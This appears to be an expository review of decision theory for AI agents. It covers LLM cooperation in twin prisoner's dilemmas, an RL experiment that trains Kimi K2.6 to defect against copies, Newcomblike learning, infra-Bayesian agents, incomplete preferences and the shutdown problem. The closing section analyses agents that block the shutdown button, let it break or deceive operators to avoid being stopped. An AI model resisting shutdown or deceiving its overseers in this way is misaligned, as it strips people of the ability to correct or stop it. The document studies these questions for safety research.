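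Claude Haiku 4.5's results are another reason not to predict a model's conduct from its general attitude. In the first experiment it never cooperated with a player whose similarity score was 100%, the case where EDT most clearly recommends cooperating. When the prompt named a source for the score, the model cooperated more as similarity rose, with high rates from about 60%, though its decision theory presumably hadn't changed.

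Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented similarity scores with measured ones. When they compared the models' answers on a very hard exam, the models differed so much that they almost always defected against each other. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, the models rated each other as highly similar and cooperated far more. A model that judges similarity this way may cooperate with a partner that only sounds like it, and a dishonest partner could presumably exploit this by copying its style of reasoning and then defecting.

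All nine models also played only brief games, with only points in a prompt at stake. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a related game with more than two players, which is probably closer to how large groups of agents will interact. So the study shows that many models can act on evidential reasoning, but a developer couldn't safely use its results to predict how models will treat their copies in practice.

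### Training Kimi to defect

In an experiment from August 2026, researchers changed the behavior of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then examined its views. They trained the model on twin prisoner's dilemmas using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward.

They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a choice that Kimi and another copy of itself would make at the same time. In one, two stallholders at a fair either hold their prices or slash them. In another, two boats share a small lake, and each captain either limits the catch or takes everything. Some prompts were more arbitrary. In one of these, Kimi had to write a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem.

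For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers and graded each by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. To see why this favours defection, suppose that 14 answers cooperate and 2 defect:

| | Average points | Compared with the group average of 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
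| Each cooperator | (13 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.73 | −0.14 |
| Each defector | (14 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.87 | +0.99 |

The same thing happens with any mixture of the two choices. The grading compares each answer with the others while holding the others fixed, which is how a causal agent evaluates its options. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though each switch from cooperation to defection lowers the group's average. Once all 16 answers defect, they all get 0, and there is nothing left to reinforce because none is above average.

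Training converged after 70 steps. At the first step, Kimi went back and forth at length about the market stalls before deciding that an identical copy would match its choice, so it held its price. At the last step, it still noticed that the other stallholder was a copy, but concluded that both would slash their prices because slashing is the dominant choice.

#### What happened to its views

The researchers then asked Kimi for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times. It was 3.4 times as likely to pick CDT as before training. Before training, its other answers were mostly FDT, UDT or similar theories, and seldom EDT itself.

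Kimi's answers to DTBench's attitude questions shifted in the same way. On 24 questions, it changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it changed the other way, a net shift of about 32% of its EDT-only answers. Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about a *stag hunt* (a game in which cooperating pays only if others cooperate too), and 3 were abstract, so Kimi had learned something more general than "defect against your copy". It still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not simply lost its grasp of the theories.

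This is the best evidence so far that conduct and stated views are connected in a language model, because the researchers changed the model's conduct and saw its stated views change too. The experiment doesn't show whether views also influence conduct. To test that, someone would have to train a model to *argue* for CDT and then watch how it plays.

The new view was also easy to undo. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered "yes" 18 times out of 20 after training, up from 0 out of 20 before. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it never answered "yes", before or after training. Most LessWrong users favour cooperating, so the two questions are nearly equivalent. Kimi's reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to conclude once again that cooperation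 is rational.

#### How much this says about ordinary training

The researchers emphasise that they have shown only that such an effect is possible. They designed the training to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to use prompts that so closely resemble the twin dilemma. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and less consistent, though there could also be far more such training. Developers might easily reverse the effect with other training. The researchers have no good estimate of how large it would be in practice.

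Some details of the prompts may also have encouraged causal reasoning. Several told Kimi that its choice had no direct effect on the other copy's and that the two choices would not necessarily match. Some also offered 10 points for defecting against a cooperator instead of 2. If every copy cooperates with probability c, the average payoff in those cases is c² + 9c(1 − c), which is highest when c is 9/16. Even an agent choosing one policy for all its copies would therefore want them to defect about 44% of the time. A reader who generally prefers FDT went further, commenting that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this experiment.

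The same calculation complicates one possible remedy. A developer could train or instruct the model to work out which policy it would want all its copies to follow, and then follow it. With the original payoffs, every copy would cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But the researchers point out that if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time, for an average of 1.125 points instead of 1. A model that couldn't randomise reliably in its own reasoning would defect too often or too rarely, and the grading would favour the defections until the model always defected.

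Teaching a model to randomise internally could be dangerous, so the researchers suggest giving it an outside source of random numbers. They also suggest the opposite approach of telling the model during training to reason by CDT. The model might then associate its defections with the instruction and stop defecting when the instruction is gone. But the instruction could also produce many more defections for training to reinforce, and some of these might carry over to other situations.

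## Repeated Newcomb problems and learning agents

In the problems discussed so far, the agent already knows how the predictor works. A program that faced the same predictor thousands of times could learn this from experience instead. If an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and improves through reinforcement learning, the method researchers used to train Kimi to defect, will it end up taking one box or two?

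### The next act or the whole policy

The theories first need versions for agents that act more than once. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The world has a hidden state, such as whether the opaque box is full, which may be connected with both what the agent sees and what it does. The agent has a fixed lifetime and plans backwards from the end, so it never adopts a plan it would later abandon.

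At each step, the agent needs the probability of its next observation e, given its history h. There are three ways to calculate it:

- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a), where a is the next act
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π), where π is everything the agent's policy would have it do later
- Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

EDT splits into two versions because later acts can also be evidence about the hidden state, but CDT does not. If someone sets the agent's later acts from outside, those acts are not evidence about the hidden state, and they can't cause anything the agent observes before them. Everitt and his co-authors prove that intervening on later acts as well leaves the causal probabilities unchanged. This is consistent with the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, because that theory intervenes on the decision rule, which the predictor responds to, rather than on the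 acts themselves.

In one example, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If it signs, the predictor will expect it to take one box. If it doesn't sign, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty.

| | Value under both forms of EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
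| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Evidential agents refuse the contract because they would take one box anyway. Causal agents sign it and then take one box to avoid the fine.

The causal agent greatly overestimates the value of staying free when it puts it at $501,000. It calculates as if an outsider will set its later act too, so it still gives the second box an even chance of being full. It would refuse to sign a $600,000 contract and then average $11,000. The causal agent that would pay up to $979,000 to be bound, by contrast, could foresee that it would take both boxes and probably find the second one empty.

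In another example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The causal agent doesn't care, since it will take both boxes either way. Both evidential agents refuse to look, for the same reason that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold when the boxes are transparent. The policy-evidential agent would assign a value of $990,000 to the policy of looking and then taking one box, but it knows it would take both boxes after looking. Evaluating whole policies therefore doesn't make an agent updateless if it can still revise its policy later.

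The two evidential theories disagree in a version of the smoking lesion in which a parasite makes people want to pet cats. Half of all agents have the parasite. An agent can see a doctor, who will cure it, but this lowers its utility by 4. If it stays at home, it may meet a kitten. Petting the kitten raises its utility by 1, and being ill lowers it by 10. Neither evidential agent would pet a kitten, because that would be a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent treats this as evidence that it is healthy even before any kitten appears, since agents that leave kittens alone are usually healthy. It values staying at home at about −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent considers only its next act, values staying at home at about −4.3 and sees the doctor.

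This disagreement depends on an odd detail of the model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still has a second, meaningless choice to make. The policy-evidential formula counts only the histories in which that choice matches the policy, which halves the weight given to falling ill without meeting a kitten. Without the meaningless choice, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and both evidential agents would see the doctor.

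Everitt and colleagues hold that a decision theory should be judged by how much utility it obtains. CDT does worse in their Newcomb examples and EDT does worse in their parasite examples, so they accept neither as final. But all their agents start with an accurate model of the world and only need to plan, whereas a learning agent has to build its model from the rewards it receives.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

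Suppose a company tests a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful driving causes fewer accidents in the test, so the company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. People then learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take longer than they did in the test, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

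*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce *Newcomblike decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the agent's act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, including its probability of choosing each act.

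Newcomb's problem can fit either model. Suppose first that the predictor forecasts the act itself and is right 99% of the time in every round, even when the agent chooses at random. An agent that tries each option many times will find that taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000, so it learns to take one box. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, because the reward depends only on the act and chance.

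Now suppose the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee its random choices. Before each round, she draws one act at random from the agent's policy and fills the second box if the draw is "one box". Let c be the probability that the agent takes one box.

| c | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
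| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row, so an agent that compares the two acts under its current policy shifts towards taking both. As it shifts, the predictor fills the box less often and both acts pay less. The agent ends up with $1,000 a round instead of a possible $1,000,000.

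Bell and colleagues think the version with a sampled policy is the more realistic one for AI. A program can make choices that are random for practical purposes, and anyone with its source code can still work out or estimate the probabilities.

### What a learner can settle on

The paper's results are about *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of each act's reward and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. They also have to explore, sometimes trying other acts to check their estimates. An *ε-greedy* learner picks a different act at random in a small share of rounds. A *softmax* learner gives every act some probability, but it gives more to acts with higher estimates and favors those acts more strongly over time.

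Suppose that a learner comes ever closer to always taking the act with the highest estimated reward, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act the policy ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If some other act were better, the learner would eventually notice and change its policy. The idea is the same as for the ratifiable acts in the adversarial offer. When the predictor samples from the policy, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

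They also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the chances of moving between states change smoothly with the policy, but a ratifiable policy can be bad. Suppose the agent and an opponent that copies its policy each choose A or B. They get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so are always choosing B, which earns half as much, and choosing A a third of the time, which averages two-thirds of a point.

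In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could gain by changing alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. Kimi's training reinforced answers directly instead of estimating the value of each act, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the training had the same bias towards defection.

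A learner that stops exploring may do better. For this case, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker result, that all the acts the agent still takes must be equally good. An agent that always takes one box meets this condition because it takes only one act. It could keep one-boxing and collect a million dollars a round, provided it never takes both boxes often enough to learn that doing so pays $1,000 more.

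### Learners that never settle

Some learners can't settle on any policy. In a repeated version of Death in Damascus where Death samples from the agent's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An ε-greedy learner can't follow this policy because it always favours one city. Whenever it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there, so the learner comes to rate Aleppo as safer and switches to favouring Aleppo.

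Softmax learners can choose both cities equally often, and in experiments they often settle on doing so. Bell and colleagues tested an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, and escaping gives 10 in either city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The softmax learners reliably found it if they became decisive slowly enough.

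But learners don't always settle on a policy. The paper's *Repellor Problem* is a game with three acts whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Near that policy, learning pushes the agent further away from it. The paper proves that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners that gradually become decisive, almost surely never settles on that policy or any other.

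A more natural example may be rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that picks its moves with the agent's own probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. In simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching between rock, paper and scissors, and stayed with each for longer and longer. The researchers conjecture that softmax learners don't settle in this game either.

The share of rounds in which an agent takes each act may settle even if its policy never does. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners such as ε-greedy ones whose exploration dies away, every act that keeps a positive share must earn the same reward for an agent that always takes that act. Always taking one box pays $1,000,000 and always taking both pays $1,000, so the shares can't settle on a mix of the two.

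An ε-greedy learner can still do surprisingly well. Suppose it nearly always takes one box but discovers through exploration that taking both pays slightly more. When it switches, the predictor expects it to take both, so the next opaque box is almost certainly empty. If the learner gives recent rewards enough weight, its estimate for taking both boxes falls so far after a single round that it switches back. It can therefore take one box in most rounds even though its policy never settles. The drift towards two-boxing is a greater risk for learners that change their policies gradually.

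### Infra-Bayesian agents

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid these problems by estimating the reward from whole policies instead of single acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments with an agent that evaluates whole policies and allows for the possibility that none of its models of the world is quite right.

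An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities when it has no good grounds for assigning any, which is known as *Knightian uncertainty*. It then picks the policy whose worst result across these hypotheses is best.

The agent stores each hypothesis as a set of probabilities μ, a scale λ and a constant b. If f is the reward, the value of a policy under that hypothesis is:

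λ × (average of f under μ) + b

The constant b accounts for outcomes that the agent has ruled out. Suppose that the agent would have won $10 if a fair coin had landed heads, and it lands tails. A Bayesian agent drops the $10 from its calculation, while an infra-Bayesian agent adds 0.5 × $10 = $5 to b. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't affect the choice if the agent has only one hypothesis, but if it has several, the addition can change which hypothesis gives the lowest result, and so which act the agent chooses. This is meant to keep later choices consistent with the original plan, as in updateless decision theory.

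The researchers first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has no Knightian uncertainty. They then gave it two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities before every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine has been paying more, because those payouts might be a lure.

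The infra-Bayesian agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents in this test, but the comparison was rather easy to win because each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that thought all the permitted pairs equally likely would also play the second machine.

In their Newcomb test, the visible box holds $1 and the other holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy, and the researchers varied the predictor's accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, the same cut-off as in the one-shot problem. Because the agent compares whole policies, it avoided the trap that catches value-based learners. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning also seems not to have affected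 the result, since a Bayesian agent that compared whole policies with the same information would make the same choices.

Only the last experiment combines learning with Knightian uncertainty. One of two machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent must learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of making the agent lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign any particular probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent starts with a fixed probability. The table shows each agent's *regret*, which is how far its expected reward fell short of what the best policy would have earned with full knowledge of the world.

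| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations, but much better than one that was badly wrong about the danger. The mistaken Bayesian agent barely improved when it explored by Thompson sampling instead, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs.

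When nearly all the worlds were safe, caution raised the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret to about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each play of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 points of regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such plays, which means the agent was avoiding the better machine almost all the time.

The researchers call their program a proof of concept. It handles only small problems in which the agent's acts don't change its situation, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No experiment has yet shown an infra-Bayesian agent learning from experience how a Newcomb predictor works.

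### Where the agent's model comes from

In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, argues that one cannot separate the question of what an agent should do from the question of how it learned its model of the world. In Kosoy's view, a kind of model means something only if there is also a method for learning models of that kind. Kosoy thinks that most work on decision theory is therefore wrong to start by giving an agent a model, perhaps a causal graph, and asking what it should do.

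Kosoy's main example is the repeated Newcomb problem. Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learner will come to take one box because that earns more, even though reinforcement learning looks like CDT in treating the agent's acts as inputs from outside the world it is modelling. The learner will believe that taking one box *causes* the money to appear. This is physically false, but nothing the learner observes will contradict it.

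That is correct if the predictor tracks the act, but not if she samples from the policy. Kosoy acknowledges later in the discussion that a predictor who responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about. The difference is whether the predictor can foresee the agent's experiments. If she can't, they work like a randomised trial and reveal the causal value of each act; if she can, they reveal the evidential value. So a developer who trains an agent against predictors influences which decision theory it appears to follow, perhaps without realising it.

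A result from Everitt and colleagues supports Kosoy's broader point. They show that for any model with a hidden state, one can build a model without a hidden state that assigns the same probability to every sequence of acts and observations. An evidential agent behaves the same way under both, but a causal agent may take both boxes under the first and one box under the second, because the second has no hidden state for its act to leave unchanged. A causal agent can learn which model is right by experimenting, but not by passive observation.

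Experiments also protect an agent from false beliefs about acts it would otherwise never take. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and looks for proofs about what it would get from each. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in formal logic, because its first half is false. They show that a program with enough time will find a proof of this statement and therefore take the $5. More thinking doesn't correct the error, but a learner that occasionally had to try the $10 would presumably discover it.

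#### Blackmail and muggings that repeat

Kosoy extends the argument to XOR blackmail using *incomplete models*, which predict some things and leave others open. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a model leaves open, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. Suppose the homeowner's problem repeats every year, with a 1% chance of termites that would cost $1,000,000. Two incomplete models fit everything she could observe:

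- Termites arrive in 1% of years, whatever she does.
- If she pays the blackmailer, there are no termites.

Under the first model, she can guarantee an average loss of no more than $10,000 a year by refusing to pay. Her guarantee under the second model is much worse, because that model doesn't specify whether a letter will arrive. In a year without a letter she can't pay, so the worst case is termites. She therefore acts on the first model and refuses, without having to decide whether paying causes the house to be sound.

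Counterfactual mugging is harder. The predictor's prize after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails, and Kosoy doubts that an agent could learn such a fact from experience. An agent that could visibly commit to paying before each toss could compare the results with and without the commitment. Demski objects that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world, and then be stuck with them forever. Kosoy answers that the commitments would have to expire. Kosoy is also not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

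#### The last predictor

Repetition can also give the agent an ordinary causal reason to take one box. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, taking one box today costs $1,000 but puts a million dollars in the box next time. If a dollar at the next meeting is worth d dollars to the agent today, taking one box is worthwhile when d is above 0.001. If the large prize were only $1,001, d would have to be above about 0.999. A causal agent would make the same calculation, so its one-boxing here is weak evidence of how it would choose in the original problem.

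Demski therefore asks about the last predictor that an agent will meet. The agent has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes. A predictor who can foresee this leaves the second box empty, and the agent does worse than a predictable one-boxer would. If everyone knows which meeting will be the last, the same reasoning may extend back to earlier meetings.

Kosoy replies that the agent must have learned somewhere that this predictor is reliable. If it learned this by meeting many predictors, one after another, it will also have learned that taking one box leads to a full box. This is a good answer for an agent that knows only what it has learned from its own rewards. But an agent could also read the predictor's source code, or hear about her record from others, and it would then understand that its choice can't affect a box she has already filled. Nozick asked what an agent should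 do when it knows this.

In a different approach, the agent learns about itself along with everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian agents with hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves. These agents predict their own acts as well as their observations, so an act can be evidence about what similar agents will do. They reason by EDT and can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with very different agents. The agents therefore expect some similarity between themselves and others from the start.

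Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among their hypotheses. Each agent's policy then becomes nearly the best response to its beliefs, although the agent may still be wrong about acts it never tries. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to UDT, that a real agent is smaller than its world, applies here too. The proofs avoid this problem by using idealised agents that consider every computable universe, whereas infra-Bayesian agents are designed not to need a true hypothesis.

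## Chains of trades and the shutdown problem

Commitment can matter even when nobody is predicting the agent. Suppose an agent has two job offers, one as an accountant and one as a clown, and prefers neither to the other. A chain of swaps, each of which the agent is willing to make, could leave it with something worse than it started with. The outcome depends on whether the agent considers each swap afresh or keeps to a plan. Some researchers expect advanced AI agents to acquire a full set of preferences because that would protect them from such losses. If these researchers are right, it will be harder to build a useful agent that lets people switch it off.

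### Having no preference

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. A person choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills is *indifferent*, so one more dollar in either envelope would decide the choice. One more dollar of salary probably wouldn't decide the choice between the two jobs. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps has *incomplete* preferences. No utility function can represent them, because if the two jobs had different utilities, the agent would prefer one of them, and if they had the same utility, the extra dollar would break the tie.

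### A chain of two swaps

Let A be the accounting job at $60,000 a year, A-minus the same job at $59,000, and B the job as a clown. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a preferential gap between B and each accounting job. It starts with A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A-minus.

A *money pump* is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. In the single-souring money pump, the agent ends up with a slightly worse ("soured") version of what it had at first.

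A myopic agent considers each swap by itself. It has no preference between A and B, or between B and A-minus, so it may swap A for B and then B for A-minus. If it decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, it ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A-minus a quarter of the time.

A sophisticated agent predicts its second choice before making its first. If it predicts that it would take A-minus, the first swap amounts to trading A for A-minus, so it refuses. If it predicts that it would keep B, it can either swap or refuse. It therefore avoids A-minus as long as it can predict its second choice. If it can predict only that a coin toss will decide that choice, the first swap gives it an even chance of B or A-minus, and the preferences described so far don't determine whether A is better than that gamble.

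A sophisticated agent can also go wrong by looking ahead. Suppose it can accept A-minus today, or wait and choose between A and B tomorrow. If it foresees that it will choose B, it has no preference between waiting and accepting A-minus. It may therefore accept A-minus, even though it could have waited and taken A.

A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start. It rules out the plan of swapping twice, because keeping A is better. It may adopt either of the other two plans, and if it swaps A for B, it then keeps B as planned.

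| Rule | What the agent compares | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | The two jobs in each swap | A, B or A-minus |
| Sophisticated choice | A and whatever it expects to end up with after swapping | A or B, if it can foresee its second choice |
| Resolute choice | Whole plans | A or B |

### The coherence argument

Some preferences guarantee a loss for an agent that acts on them one swap at a time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap and keep going round the circle until its money runs out. An agent that maximises expected utility can't have such preferences. *Coherence arguments* generalise from cases like this. As Tarsney summarises the idea, which he attributes to Yudkowsky but is sceptical of, any process that optimises agents will penalise and so eliminate sure losses, and the resulting agents can then be described as expected-utility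 maximisers.

To reach that conclusion, the argument also has to rule out preferential gaps, and the chain of job offers is a standard attempt to do so. An agent with gaps may lose in that chain, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggests it can prevent the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A-minus, and it can keep its gaps.

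A chain can also lead to something better. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for an anchovy pizza, which it could then swap for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. If it swaps only for things it strictly prefers, it avoids the first kind of chain, but here it stays with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni.

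John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences would therefore gain by committing to certain swaps. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and its present habits give it a 10% chance of pepperoni, 40% of mushroom and 50% of anchovy. A commitment that changed these chances to 40%, 10% and 50% would make the agent better off however anchovy compares with the others, because its chance of anchovy would stay the same. With enough commitments like this, the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete.

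Thornley answers that an agent that can see the whole chain doesn't need a commitment, because it can plan to trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni. An agent that can't see the chain doesn't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth replies that real agents are usually somewhere in between, since they know more offers may come but not which ones. Thornley thinks such an agent can use probabilities. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it could later swap anchovy for pepperoni, and it would certainly make that swap, then taking the anchovy pizza gives it an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. It can compare that gamble with the mushroom pizza and take whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake.

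Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger if a designer or a training process makes the commitment for an agent that can't look ahead, but the benefit still depends on which chains the agent will meet. Suppose that in some chains the agent can get an improved A only by first choosing B, and in others an improved B only by first choosing A. If both kinds are equally common and the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first kind makes up 60% of cases, always choosing B lowers the probability of a miss to 0.4. Training might therefore close some of an agent's gaps, and Thornley admits that this could be an obstacle. But whether it does would depend on the training environment, so the coherence argument can't show that this will happen to every capable agent.

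### Petersen's rule and trammelling

Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality is a general rule for agents with gaps. At each choice, the agent considers the plans still open to it. It discards any plan that is worse than another, along with any that is exactly as good as a discarded one. If several plans are left, it drops those it would have ruled out earlier, unless that would leave none.

In the job chain, an agent that has reached B has no preference between keeping it and swapping it for A-minus. It keeps B because at the start it would have ruled out ending up with A-minus, since A was available and better, but it would not have ruled out B.

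Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as it knows the structure of its decision tree. This is true whether the agent makes a new plan at every step, works backwards or is resolute. For agents that make a new plan at every step, Petersen assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent would do afterwards. That assumption fails with the transparent boxes, but the proof for agents that work backwards doesn't need it.

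Critics worry about an effect called *trammelling*. An agent that follows the rule and holds B will reliably refuse A-minus, which looks to an observer like a preference for B. Thornley accepts that in money pumps, resolute agents with gaps behave as if they were indifferent between A and B but preferred both to A-minus. If every new choice closes another gap in this way, the agent may eventually act just like an expected-utility maximiser.

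Petersen thinks this confuses what an agent chooses with what it had to choose. Suppose a mule is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water, and next time it might.

Unexpected offers are harder for Petersen. Suppose the agent picks B over A, believing the choice is final, and is then surprised with an offer of A-minus, a worse version of A. It must refuse to avoid ending up with something worse than A, which it could have had, even though it would have had no preference between B and A-minus if those had been its only options from the start. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, but he proves that it has a limit in trees without chance events. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank options within each group but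 not across groups, it can always choose freely among the best options in each group, which number at least as many as the groups.

Wentworth is not reassured, because safety depends on what the agent actually does. If it picks one plan arbitrarily and then defends it against any interference, the fact that it could have picked another does little to make it safe. Petersen agrees that his rule alone would not make an agent safe.

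### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley argues that agents with complete preferences are unlikely to meet all three conditions.

He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory*. Suppose that the agent's job is to make money for its owner. To be useful, it must prefer a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to an equally long one in which it makes $1. In a third, shorter trajectory, someone presses the button early. If the agent is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $1 one, it must prefer the $2 one to the short one, and if it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 one, it must prefer the short one to the $1 one. So an agent without gaps in its preferences can't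 lack a preference between the short trajectory and each of the long ones.

Adding long trajectories in which the agent makes $3, $4 and so on doesn't help, because the agent can be indifferent between the short trajectory and at most one of them. In every other comparison it prefers either the later shutdown or the earlier one, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button. An agent that wanted an earlier shutdown could also cause trouble, since it could behave badly to get people to press the button.

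Thornley proposes solving the problem with an agent that ranks trajectories of the same length but has a preferential gap between any two of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. An agent rarely knows exactly when it will shut down, so Thornley adds a principle called *Timestep Dominance*. The agent prefers one action to another if the first is at least as good given each possible shutdown time and better given some.

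In one of Thornley's examples, blocking the button costs the agent 1 unit of utility but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Utility if it shuts down early | Utility if it shuts down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 90% |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 10% |

An expected-utility maximiser blocks the button, because blocking has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance leaves the button alone, because that is better by 1 no matter when the shutdown comes. This agent's choice doesn't depend on the chances in the last column.

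If this works, trammelling is much less of a threat. Trammelling can turn a preferential gap into a preference, but it can't reverse an existing preference, and this agent already prefers to leave the button alone. But the argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off, and Thornley thinks people can ensure that it always does, at least slightly.

A reader of his proposal gave several examples in which resisting shutdown might have no downside for the agent. The agent could disable the button in a spare moment without neglecting its work. Deceiving its operators might be easier than gathering accurate data for them. If the button needed maintenance, the agent could save effort by letting it break. In such cases, leaving the button alone or maintaining it would no longer dominate, and the gaps in the agent's preferences would allow it to resist shutdown or not.

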